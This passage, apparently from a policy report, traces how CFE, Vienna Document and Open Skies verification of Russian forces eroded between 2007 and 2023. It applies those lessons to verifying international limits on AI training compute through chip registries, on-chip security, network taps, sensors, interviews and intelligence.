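The *annual declarations* would show the neighbour where the brigades are normally based and what equipment they have. They would not reveal the move, because the brigades take their tanks with them and each unit's holdings stay the same.

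Whether the neighbour receives an *exercise notification* depends on how the host organises the brigades. If they train under one command, the totals exceed 9,000 troops and 250 tanks, so the host must notify the neighbour six weeks ahead. The neighbour still has no right to send observers, because the totals are below 13,000 troops and 300 tanks. If each brigade trains under its own command, the host doesn't have to announce anything. The host can also call a *snap exercise*, a surprise test of readiness, which it doesn't have to announce until the troops start. If a snap exercise ends within 72 hours, the host doesn't have to allow observers, however large the exercise is. *Arms Control Arrangements under the Aegis of the OSCE* (Dunay, 2017) describes governments moving units between commands to stay under the thresholds.

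Inspectors might do better. A CFE team that happened to choose one of the home bases would find the tanks gone and could ask where they were. A Vienna Document team could go to the training grounds and see both the troops and the tanks, unless other states had already used the year's three inspections.

An *overflight* took at least four days to arrange, because the neighbour had to give 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived and then wait another 24 hours after handing over the flight plan. The aircraft could fly below the clouds that block optical satellites, and its photographs could distinguish tanks from other armoured vehicles. But the crew could not see tanks under trees or roofs, count soldiers or learn their orders. A snap exercise that lasted 72 hours would be over before an aircraft requested on the first day could take off, so neither observers nor aircraft could monitor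 it.

The different kinds of evidence were more useful together. If photographs showed 270 tanks and the declarations listed 90 for each brigade, an analyst could infer that three whole brigades had probably left their bases, and inspectors could then check which ones. The combined evidence would not establish why the brigades had moved.

Under a Vienna Document procedure, the neighbour could ask the host to explain unusual military activities. The host has 48 hours to reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy the neighbour, the two sides meet within another 48 hours, and then all members meet within 48 more. The process takes up to six days, plus the time it takes to make each request, and it works only if the host is willing to answer.

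### The end of CFE inspections in Russia

The CFE ceilings balanced two alliances, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and its former members began joining NATO in 1999. That year all thirty CFE members signed an adapted treaty with separate ceilings for each country. It would have raised the share of units open to inspection from 15% to 20%. Richter estimated that this would have meant 60 to 70 inspections a year in Russia.

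NATO governments would not ratify the adapted treaty until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and in December 2007 Russia suspended the original treaty. Richter thinks the West gave up a strategically important agreement for leverage over two local disputes, and settled neither. But the adapted treaty allowed foreign troops on a member's territory only with that member's consent, a rule McCausland considers critical for the new democracies of Eastern Europe. If NATO had ratified the treaty while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, the rule would have had two exceptions from the start.

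CFE inspections in Russia fell from almost 50 a year to none, and the other agreements did not make up for them. The Vienna Document still allowed only about six checks a year in 2021. Open Skies flights over Russia and Belarus remained capped at 42, and members flew about 500 between 2002 and 2021, or fewer than 30 a year on average. These totals don't show whether members flew more often after 2007. Even a full quota of flights could not have replaced inspections, because observers in an aircraft can't see inside a depot or check a serial number.

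Other states lost detailed knowledge of where Russia kept its equipment. Losing the ceilings mattered less, because most armies had shrunk far below them and the ceilings were keeping few governments from building more tanks.

NATO governments kept sending Russia CFE data for almost four years after Russia stopped sending them its own. In late 2011, the United States and 23 other countries stopped carrying out some of their obligations towards Russia, but they continued to apply the treaty among themselves and with the remaining members.

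### Exercises that stayed under the threshold

Without CFE inspections, the Vienna Document's rules on exercises mattered more, and Russia used the gaps in them. Watson (2020), in *Strengthening Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, cites Russian media reports of at least 95,000 troops in the 2015 Tsentr exercise and more than 120,000 soldiers and civilians in the 2016 Kavkaz exercise. Russia declared neither as exceeding 13,000 troops. It also divided large exercises among different commands, and from 2013 it held four to six large snap exercises a year.

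In 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad. Belarus announced 12,700 participants, 300 short of the number that requires observers. Estimates in NATO circles were about 70,000 or more, Lithuania's was 140,000 and Ukraine's was over 240,000. Richter considers the outside estimates vastly exaggerated. He also argues that Russia was not using a loophole, since all members had agreed to count only land forces and their support under a single command, and a modern exercise also includes air defence, naval and other forces.

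Western exercises also exceeded their notified size. Sweden notified 12,500 troops for its Aurora exercise in 2017, but 21,500 took part, about 1.7 times as many. NATO notified 37,000 for Trident Juncture in 2018, but 50,000 took part, about 1.35 times as many. Russia would not admit that Tsentr 2015 exceeded 13,000 troops, but at least seven times that number took part. Counting rules that leave out parts of the armed forces probably explain some of the Russian gap, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

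Members could change the rules only by consensus. Before 2014 Russia proposed several revisions, but the United States showed no interest. After Russia seized Crimea that year, Western governments wanted lower thresholds and tighter rules for snap exercises, and Russia refused. It suspected that NATO wanted to watch Russian troops without accepting new limits on its own.

Open Skies filled part of the gap at first. Between March and July 2014, Western members made 22 flights over Russia and Ukraine, and the pictures gave every member the same evidence about the crisis. Then Open Skies began to fail too. Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia as independent states and restricted flights near their borders, and Georgia responded by barring Russian flights. Because of the dispute, members could not agree on quotas for 2018, and only one special mission took place that year. In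 September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian flight observe that year's Tsentr exercise, the kind of activity that other states had trouble following through the Vienna Document.

### The departures from Open Skies

The United States announced its withdrawal from Open Skies in May 2020 and left that November. It complained that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and was using the treaty for espionage. It also argued that American satellites took better pictures. Richter answers that the treaty's advantage was that countries collected evidence jointly, so nobody could dismiss it as another country's selective intelligence. The United States offered to share intelligence with its allies instead, but this would make countries without satellites more dependent on the United States.

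The United States had flown about 200 of the 500 missions over Russia and Belarus. Twelve European governments wanted to keep the treaty going without the United States. Russia asked them to guarantee that it could still photograph American forces in Europe, and that they would not give the United States pictures of Russia. Russia found their replies unsatisfactory and left in December 2021. It had flown 87% of its missions over Europe, so by leaving it gave up a good deal of information to stay on equal terms with the United States.

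The remaining 32 members still make some flights, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Major instruments of European conventional arms control*, but they cannot fly over Russia. By the winter of 2021 the Vienna Document was the only one of the three agreements under which Russia still accepted any checks.

That winter Russian forces were gathering near Ukraine. OSCE members raised the alarm through the procedure for unusual activities, much as in the example above, and got as far as the meeting of all members, which Russia refused to attend in February 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the same month. More inspections would probably not have stopped the invasion, since arms control can reduce the risk of a war that nobody intends but cannot prevent a deliberate one (Zagorski 2024, *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE after the War*). Arms control can still give the victim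 more warning.

### The last pieces in 2023

In 2023 Russia announced that it would no longer supply data for the Vienna Document's annual exchange. On 7 November it completed its withdrawal from the CFE Treaty, and NATO's members suspended the treaty the same day. (Accounts differ on how many did. The list on nonproliferation-elearning.eu names the United States and four other NATO members, along with Belarus.)

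There had been no CFE inspections in Russia for sixteen years when it withdrew, so its withdrawal did not reduce them. NATO's suspension affected what was left of the treaty elsewhere. Zagorski reports that one motive for the suspension was to stop information from reaching Russia through its ally Belarus, which was still a party to the treaty and entitled to data on American deployments. Another was to give the United States more freedom to move forces on NATO's northern flank.

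By 2024, Zagorski was describing the Vienna Document as "not operational" because of the war. Other members can still exchange data under it, but they learn little about the army that worries most of them.

The table shows how many checks other states could carry out in Russia each year.

| Period | CFE inspections | Vienna Document checks | Open Skies flights (quota shared with Belarus) |
|---|---|---|---|
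| 2002 – Dec 2007 | Almost 50 | 3 inspections, plus 1 visit per 60 units | Up to 42 |
| Dec 2007 – Dec 2021 | 0 | About 6 (2021 figure) | Up to 42, almost none in 2018 |
| Dec 2021 – 2023 | 0 | About 6 on paper | 0 |
| Since 2023 | 0 | Not operating, and no Russian data | 0 |

### Did it help to have three agreements?

One reading is that dividing the work among several agreements helped. After Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, other states could still fly over its territory for fourteen years and received its annual data for about sixteen. If a single treaty had contained the ceilings, the data exchange and the flights, the suspension might have ended all three at once, in which case the 22 flights of 2014 would not have happened.

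The agreements could also keep working through a serious diplomatic break. Russia cut most of its ties with NATO when the alliance bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, but the talks on adapting the CFE Treaty still reached a major agreement within days. Russia also used the Vienna Document to send observers to NATO forces in Macedonia and Albania. NATO's commander feared that the observers would pass his troops' positions to the Serbs, and NATO let them see so little in Macedonia that Russia said the observation had not really taken place.

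The other reading is that all three depended on relations between Russia and the West, and so failed together. The same quarrels kept returning. The Russian presence in Georgia blocked the adapted CFE Treaty, and the status of Georgia's breakaway regions later stopped a year of Open Skies flights. The Crimean crisis ended any chance of agreement on the Vienna Document. Dunay calls the document a "fair-weather" instrument, and thinks disputes like the one over flights near Georgia can be settled only by dealing with the underlying conflict. (American officials also weakened it. After the experience in Macedonia, they argued that its reporting and observation rules don't apply during armed conflict.)

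"Failed together" seems too strong for a decline that lasted sixteen years. But the second reading better explains why so little was left when states most needed it. Roughly speaking, the most intrusive checks ended first, and the arrangement that gave the host the most control over what others saw lasted longest. The three agreements gave the West and Russia more time, but the two sides didn't use it to repair any of them, and each at some point blocked a change that the other wanted.

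One argument against separating the agreements is that it let Russia give up the CFE inspections in 2007 and still photograph NATO bases. Under a single package, Russia would have lost the flights as well if it suspended the inspections. It might then have hesitated, although it gave up the flights over Europe in 2021 anyway.

### What to write down before signing an AI agreement

Someone dividing the work of an AI agreement in the same way could start by listing, for each instrument, what only it can show and what other states could still see if it ended. The table does this for four possible instruments. It assumes that the training cap comes with inspections inside data centres, and that when one instrument ends, the others stay in force.

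| Instrument | What only this one shows | What remains visible if it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap with inspections | What the chips were used for, and how large each run was | The number and location of chips, plans that developers announce, and the size and power use of buildings |
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, including those at small sites | The last inventory, the inspected data centres, and large buildings seen from outside |
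| Advance notice of large runs | What a developer intends to train, before it starts | Runs that inspectors discover during or after training |
| Shared satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites, with evidence that every member can examine | Whatever the major powers see with their own satellites and choose to share |

The training cap is like the CFE Treaty in this respect, since no other agreement shows what the chips were used for. The drafters could add a fallback like the one for a failed registry. If the cap's inspections stopped, the registry's inspectors could automatically gain the right to examine computing logs and to make 50 visits a year instead of six. European governments had no such clause. To replace the CFE inspections after 2007, they could increase the Vienna Document's quotas only with the consent of Russia, which had just ended those inspections. A government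 determined to hide something might refuse the extra visits too, but it would then be breaking a second agreement, which would give other states a much clearer warning.

The thresholds need similar care. Suppose developers must report training runs above 10²² FLOP, and the rule counts each company separately. Ten subsidiaries could take turns training the same model, each stopping at 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and put 9 × 10²² FLOP into it without reporting anything. The rule should add up all the computation that goes into a model, whoever performs it.

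The drafters should also decide who stops receiving data when a state leaves. NATO members worried that Belarus would pass their information to Russia, and in an AI registry with thirty members, one could easily pass data to a state that had left. If the remaining members' only remedy is to suspend the registry, one departure could end it for all of them.

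## Combining ways to verify an AI limit

Other states could monitor the Russian army through declarations, inspections and overflights, but all three depended on Russia's consent, and Russia withdrew it from one after another. Verifiers of an AI limit could use more varied methods, from power sensors in data centres to interviews with engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. If the layers really are independent, verifiers could lose one or two and still check compliance.

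Most of this is still a plan. Baker and colleagues drew on technical literature and 18 expert interviews, and their working paper had not gone through formal peer review when it appeared. They consider only computation that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. At the speeds assumed earlier, 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run just above the MIRI draft's cap might be too small for these methods to detect reliably.

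### The two jobs

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. The first is to check the uses of computing power that a state declares. Verifiers have to confirm that a model came from the code and data the state named, and then test whether the model complies with the rules. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, in data centres the verifiers know about and in ones they don't.

At a known data centre, verifiers rule out undeclared uses by accounting for all the chips' time. Ten thousand chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared work needed only 200,000, the verifiers have to find out whether the chips were idle for the other 40,000.

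Doing one verification job well does not make up for doing the other badly, because a government that wanted to cheat would choose the violation it was most likely to get away with. Suppose verifiers would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres (both figures are invented). A careful cheat would then use a hidden data centre and face about a 30% chance of being caught, and extra checks on declared runs would not raise that chance. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on monitored facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden chips. That looks like a mistake, although they caution that research on finding hidden sites may progress more slowly.

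### The six layers

The first layer is *security features inside the AI chips*. One existing feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then record the chip's work and sign the record. Another, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. A chip with both features could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. This is more direct evidence than any other layer offers, but the host government, its AI companies and the chip designers would all have to cooperate.

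Parts of this already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, current versions of confidential computing for AI chips don't cover work spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands.

Security is a harder problem. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so the discovery of one flaw could disable this layer in every chip of the same design. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip monitoring, which would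 then take four more years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, a programme started now would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

*Network taps*, the second layer, copy a sample of the data passing between servers or chips so that verifiers can compare it with the declared work. The host has to allow the devices and either leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys. Technicians could add taps to existing data centres, but the most revealing kind, with access to all the data passing between individual chips, would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary parts. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think engineers might be able to design and install some devices outside the chips within several months, but say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

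*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting the taps at the edge of the data centre instead. A device on every cable to the outside would compute a *hash* of the traffic, a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The verifiers would receive only the fingerprints, and the host would keep the data. The verifiers would later choose some fingerprints, and the host would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks it against the declared work. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

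The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out of the building through the monitored cables without leaving a record, but it would not prevent the computation itself. It would also reveal nothing about undeclared data centres. It is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

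The third layer uses *analogue sensors* to measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals from outside the chips. Verifiers use these measurements to estimate how much computing took place, then compare the estimate with the declared total. The sensors can show how busy the chips were but not whether the declaration describes the work correctly, so verifiers also re-run random segments of the declared training on computers they trust. The host has to allow the sensors in and hand over the segments, and both sides have to accept that the trusted computers are secure.

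Such measurements have a margin of error. If it were 5% (an invented figure) at a site with 100,000 chips, the verifiers could be unable to account for the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. A smaller margin might require a sensor for every chip, and therefore millions of sensors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, under cooperative conditions, software using such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to deceive it.

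The other three layers depend on people, and large AI projects involve many of them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A *whistleblower programme*, the fourth layer, would show staff some of what their employer had declared and let them report discrepancies privately, perhaps for a reward. It requires no new technology, so governments could set one up quickly, and they could even run it from abroad without the host country's help. But staff would then miss the regular face-to-face meetings with verifiers that make it harder for an employer or government to silence them.

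*Interviews*, the fifth layer, can produce evidence even from people who don't want to reveal anything, because false accounts may contradict one another. The host has to make its staff available, and the results depend on how well those staff lie. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

*National intelligence*, the sixth layer, includes human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations. It is the only layer that needs nothing from the host, though good counter-intelligence can defeat it. Harack and colleagues think such methods can show the broad outline of another state's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably reveal what its data centres compute. These methods are therefore probably more useful for finding hidden sites than for checking declarations.

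All three layers would weaken if AI systems did most of the research. Baker and colleagues still expect some people to remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Harack and colleagues consider staff-based methods too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone, but value them because governments could introduce them fairly quickly.

### Tracking chips and finding data centres

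Baker and colleagues list satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, not among the six layers, because the images alone can't settle any part of either job. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that size, the cooling equipment sets a data centre apart from most other buildings. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. The estimate comes from this single analysis and assumes nobody has tried to hide the site.

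Electricity records can help, but another state would need the local power company's cooperation to see them. They are also of little use for identifying smaller projects. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each draw roughly that much. Even a steady draw of 10 megawatts could come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

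In a public search, Epoch AI located only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it could name the owners of more than three quarters of them. An inspector who knows that a company owns 50,000 chips still needs to know where they are. The search covered only large facilities, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips instead of searching for the buildings that house them. Few factories make advanced chips, so a register could record each chip as it left the factory. Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none were removed. This would require permission to enter the data centres but no new technology.

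A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version of this method as available in the near term. It cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, because they doubt that current chips can stop a well-equipped state from obtaining the secret key that identifies each chip.

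Both methods work best for unsold chips. For chips already sold, a register would have to rely on owners' declarations and whatever investigators could trace. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced even after more work with public sources. These chips aren't necessarily hidden, since many probably belong to small firms, but their number sets a rough upper bound on the size of a secret cluster.

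### What could begin now

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods they examined need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors can check a chip in person if it cannot securely report its location. If nobody can certify what a group of chips is computing, inspectors can check how the chips are connected. A group of 128 chips might be allowed fast connections to one another but only slow connections to everything else. The chips could still process users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would examine the cables and equipment without seeing any code.

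Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* casts doubt on connection limits because developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Connection limits may therefore be useful early on but lose value over time. Where monitoring leaves doubts, the host could switch the chips off and let inspectors check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten reserve a complete shutdown of the facility for cases where even that leaves uncertainty.

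Access can't make up for the limits of capability tests, though. MIRI's *Summary*, an updated account of Scher and Thiergart's paper, says that as of 2026 AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. MIRI also notes that companies now sell chips specialised for running models. These chips would probably be inefficient for training, but their makers didn't design them to prevent it, so inspectors would have to include them in a register.

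Harack and colleagues consider what verifiers could do under unfavourable conditions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms quickly make a given amount of computing more powerful, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty covers this secret work too. Under these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then. States can already verify agreements to pool resources, for example in a joint research centre.

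This is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's view that some inspections could begin at once, because those inspections would confirm fairly coarse facts, such as how many chips a site has, how they are connected and whether they are on. Harack and colleagues are mostly concerned with proving which rules a computation followed. An early agreement would probably have to rely on coarse facts and accept that it restricted more harmless work than necessary.

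*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) describes two trials that have started. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs the declared work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes what it finds, including failures. These descriptions come from the firms themselves, and a rack holds far fewer chips than a data centre with 100,000.

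| Stage in 2026 | Methods |
|---|---|
| In use, mostly for other purposes | On-site inspections, cameras, satellite images, national intelligence, export controls, cloud companies' billing records |
| Small trials | Confidential tests of models, re-running declared work from one rack, attempts to defeat verification at a test site |
| Designed in some detail | Fingerprints of data-centre traffic, remote checks of a chip's location |
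| Major parts missing | Certificates for training on thousands of chips, taps between individual chips, estimates of total computing from sensors, a data centre that rival states both trust |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The ratings are based on published research, so they may not reflect classified work.

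### How independent are the layers?

The six layers draw on different kinds of evidence. A flaw in a chip would not affect a power meter, and a flaw in either would not change what an engineer remembers. Having several layers may even make a violation easier to detect, because defeating one layer could increase the chance of detection by another. For example, a government would need skilled people to tamper with chips, and Baker and colleagues point out that any of them might talk.

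However, all three technical layers have trouble with data centres that existed before the agreement. Equipment that blocks forbidden work on a chip or server can help only if somebody has installed it. Baker and colleagues concede that verifiers would first have to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably through human sources and satellite images. The technical layers are therefore a weak backup for the human ones at old hidden sites.

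Network taps and sensors also depend on trusted computers to analyse what they record. Harack and colleagues propose two schemes for checking computations, one based on confidential computing in the chips and the other on network hardware. Both schemes rely on fingerprints of the data, physical monitoring of the hardware, very strong security, and a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, although Harack and colleagues describe them as independent mechanisms because each has a different basis for trust. If one party withdrew from the neutral data centre, verifiers could not complete the checks under either scheme.

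Technical change could also weaken several layers at once. The three technical layers monitor AI chips, so all of them would miss dangerous training on ordinary consumer hardware if that became practical. Baker and colleagues think the human layers might still work, because such a project would probably need many accomplices.

The most serious shared weakness is dependence on the host's consent. The host has to allow the taps and sensors, accept chips that report on its work, and make staff available for interviews. A whistleblower programme also works much better with the host's help. If the host breaks off relations, only intelligence gathering continues unchanged. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several layers at once. Replacing immature technology with physical access makes such a failure more likely, because inspectors and cameras need the host's permission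 every day.

"Largely independent" therefore seems fair for technical failures but too optimistic for political ones. Russia, for example, ended the CFE inspections without having to defeat any inspection equipment.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a state violates the limit, and each of three layers has a separate chance of detecting it within a year. National intelligence has a 50% chance, on-site inspections with sensors 40%, and staff interviews 30%. Nobody knows the real figures, and these are invented. If the layers are independent, the chance that all three miss the violation is

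0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

so together they detect it 79% of the time. If a diplomatic break ends the inspections and interviews, only intelligence remains, and detection falls to 50%. If the chance of such a break is 30%, overall detection is

0.7 × 79% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 70%

Overall detection falls from 79% to 70% when a single event has a 30% chance of stopping both inspections and interviews. It would fall almost as far, to about 72%, if each had a 30% chance of stopping for unrelated reasons, but both would then be missing only 9% of the time instead of 30%. A common cause therefore does harm mainly by making the worst case, losing both, more frequent, which the average detection rate doesn't show.

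The chance of a break also affects which layer a government should improve. Without breaks, making either intelligence or inspections ten percentage points more likely to detect a violation would raise overall detection by about four points. With a 30% chance of a break, the same improvement would add about six points if made to intelligence and about two and a half if made to inspections.

A government may also be more likely to violate a limit during a break, or may cause the break to do so. If half of all violations happened during breaks, the overall detection rate would be about 65%.

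The calculation's biggest omission is *delay*. At the speeds assumed earlier, a cluster of 1,000 chips completes a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. If the 79% chance of detection is spread evenly over the year, the chance of detecting the run before it ends is

1 − 0.21^(29/365) ≈ 12%

It is about 5% with intelligence alone. So a system that catches nearly four out of five violations in a year would catch only about one in eight of these runs in time. Other states could still punish the violator afterwards, but the model would exist, and somebody could copy it.

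The delay would differ between methods. A sensor could raise an alarm within days, whereas an engineer might hesitate for months before reporting. Methods that detect preparations could be more useful than their annual detection rates suggest. If a register showed, two months before a run began, that 1,000 chips were missing, other governments would have about three months to react instead of one.

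An alarm would also rarely settle whether a violation had occurred. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. The calculation leaves out the time these steps take, false alarms, and the chance that other governments refuse to believe a true alarm. This last problem may be worst during a break, when the remaining evidence comes from intelligence that its owner is reluctant to publish.

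The example also uses a single detection rate for each layer, although the rate depends on the violation. Interviews might have a 30% chance of exposing a project with 500 staff but almost no chance of exposing one with ten.

### Which methods can have separate agreements

Some of these methods could operate under their own laws or agreements, before any limit exists and after it ends. Others need both sides to accept a detailed set of linked obligations.

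| Method | Where the rules could be | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | No agreement necessary | Nobody's |
| Export controls | National law | The exporting state's |
| Chip registry | A separate agreement, or national registers that share data | States that make or host the chips |
| Counting chips on site | A separate inspection agreement | The host's |
| Whistleblower protection | National law, with an international clause on contact with foreign verifiers | The host's, for the full programme |
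| Chip certificates, taps, sensors and re-running of declared work | One agreement with a joint technical annex | Both sides', in detail |

*Export controls* can help verification by keeping chips in fewer countries. Scher and Thiergart note that this reduces the number of governments that must take part. But export controls and verification can also be substitutes. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how buyers used their chips, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. A government could offer to relax its controls in return for inspections, and tighten them again if the inspections stopped. But the other side might reasonably worry that the controls would stay in place whatever it did.

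A *chip registry* is probably the best candidate for an early separate agreement. It supports a limit on training, and governments can also use it to detect smuggling, so they have a reason to maintain it even if the limit lapses. It needs cooperation from the states that hold chips, because if only exporting states kept records, they would know where chips went at first but could lose track after a resale.

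Governments can also act alone to make later inspections easier. Harack and colleagues recommend building AI data centres away from secret military equipment, because a state is more likely to admit foreign inspectors if there is little else for them to see.

*Whistleblower protection* is harder to divide. A country can pass its own law against punishing people who report violations, and that law would remain in force if a treaty collapsed. But an engineer can expose a false declaration only if she has seen it, and she can speak to a foreign verifier only if the law does not treat this as espionage. The agreement that requires the declarations should therefore also give engineers the right to see them and to speak to foreign verifiers.

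Methods that check computations need the most tightly linked obligations. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a fingerprint is useless unless the host has to keep the matching data. Keeping the data achieves little unless verifiers can demand a sample, and the sample needs a secure facility that both sides trust. If these obligations were in four agreements with different expiry dates, the check would end when the first one lapsed. They should be in one agreement with one set of definitions, even if the limit and the chip registry are in other agreements.

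That agreement could also make a break in inspections less harmful. The parties could require the devices to keep recording during the break, and send the fingerprints to a third country. When inspections resumed, verifiers could demand samples from the missing months and check them. A host that intended to cheat would probably disconnect the devices. But if something like a pandemic stopped inspections, as happened under New START, a host that had kept to the limit could prove it afterwards.

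## Exchanging information without exposing secrets

A government that lets foreign verifiers into its data centres can prove that it is keeping to a limit, but it also reveals information about its AI programme to a rival. It may therefore refuse inspections even when it intends to comply. The agreement's designers have to work out how much each side can reveal at a risk it will accept, and whether exchanging information is worthwhile even before there is a limit to check.

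### Why proof can be dangerous

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI. A state will accept a limit only if it can tell whether its rival is complying. Sometimes it can tell from outside, but otherwise the rival has to let inspectors in. The inspectors may also discover weaknesses that their government could exploit in a later crisis or war, so the rival will limit their access. If they get less access than they need to check compliance, the two states will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer the limit to an arms race.

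An agreement is possible only if the host will grant at least the minimum access the monitoring state needs. When both states accept the limit, this has to hold in both directions. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year for a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the Soviet Union would grant at most three inspections and the United States needed at least seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

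Suppose, for illustration, that seismometers recorded 20 suspicious tremors a year, one a secret test and the rest earthquakes, and that inspectors chose sites at random. The seven inspections Washington wanted would have had a 35% chance of including the test, and the three Khrushchev offered would have had a 15% chance. If better seismometers had ruled out ten of the earthquakes, three inspections would have had a 30% chance, and Washington could have accepted Khrushchev's offer without giving up much. But if all 20 tremors had remained suspicious and Moscow had restricted what inspectors could see, so that they recognised a test only half the time, Washington would have needed 14 inspections to get back to 35%.

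### Where AI data centres fall

The gap between m and h depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley also summarises, look at how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how far the technology is integrated into civilian industry. Inspectors need more access if outsiders can't tell the uses apart, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to weapons if the technology is deeply integrated.

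| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration into civilian industry |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Fairly easy, from outside | Low |
| Biotechnology | Hard, because one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents | High |
| AI data centres | Hard, although the largest buildings are easy to find | High |

Daley places AI data centres "uneasily between the cases". A large cluster is easier to monitor than a fermenter because it is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and chips from a few suppliers. But the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of one training run might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did secret work.

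Data centres seem closer to biotechnology than to missiles if judged only by Vaynman and Volpe's two measures. Applying the same rule to every large training run, whatever its purpose, would partly avoid the difficulty of telling those purposes apart, but it would not reduce integration. Keeping AI data centres separate from secret military work, as Harack and colleagues recommend, would reduce it, though this would be expensive where the two already share a building.

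### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's central claim is that verification problems in AI make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so the other side becomes less sure that this government is complying. Politicians and officials whose approval the agreement needs point to this doubt and ask for more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

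AI could speed up the loop, because systems that help verifiers find a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips certifies each week only whether it is doing declared training. If it answers yes for twelve weeks and then no for four, the rival knows roughly how long the run took. At the speeds assumed earlier, the rival can also calculate that the run used at most about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From other weeks' answers, it may learn how often the developer starts new runs and how often its chips fail. The rival can also store the answers and analyse them years later with better systems, so a cautious host will judge the risk by what those systems might find.

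Opponents of an agreement can also make political use of doubts about verification. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which governments decided how much checking was adequate. A state could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that would make this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science did not settle which risk was acceptable. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, where an opponent could treat every imaginable way to evade a compute threshold as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

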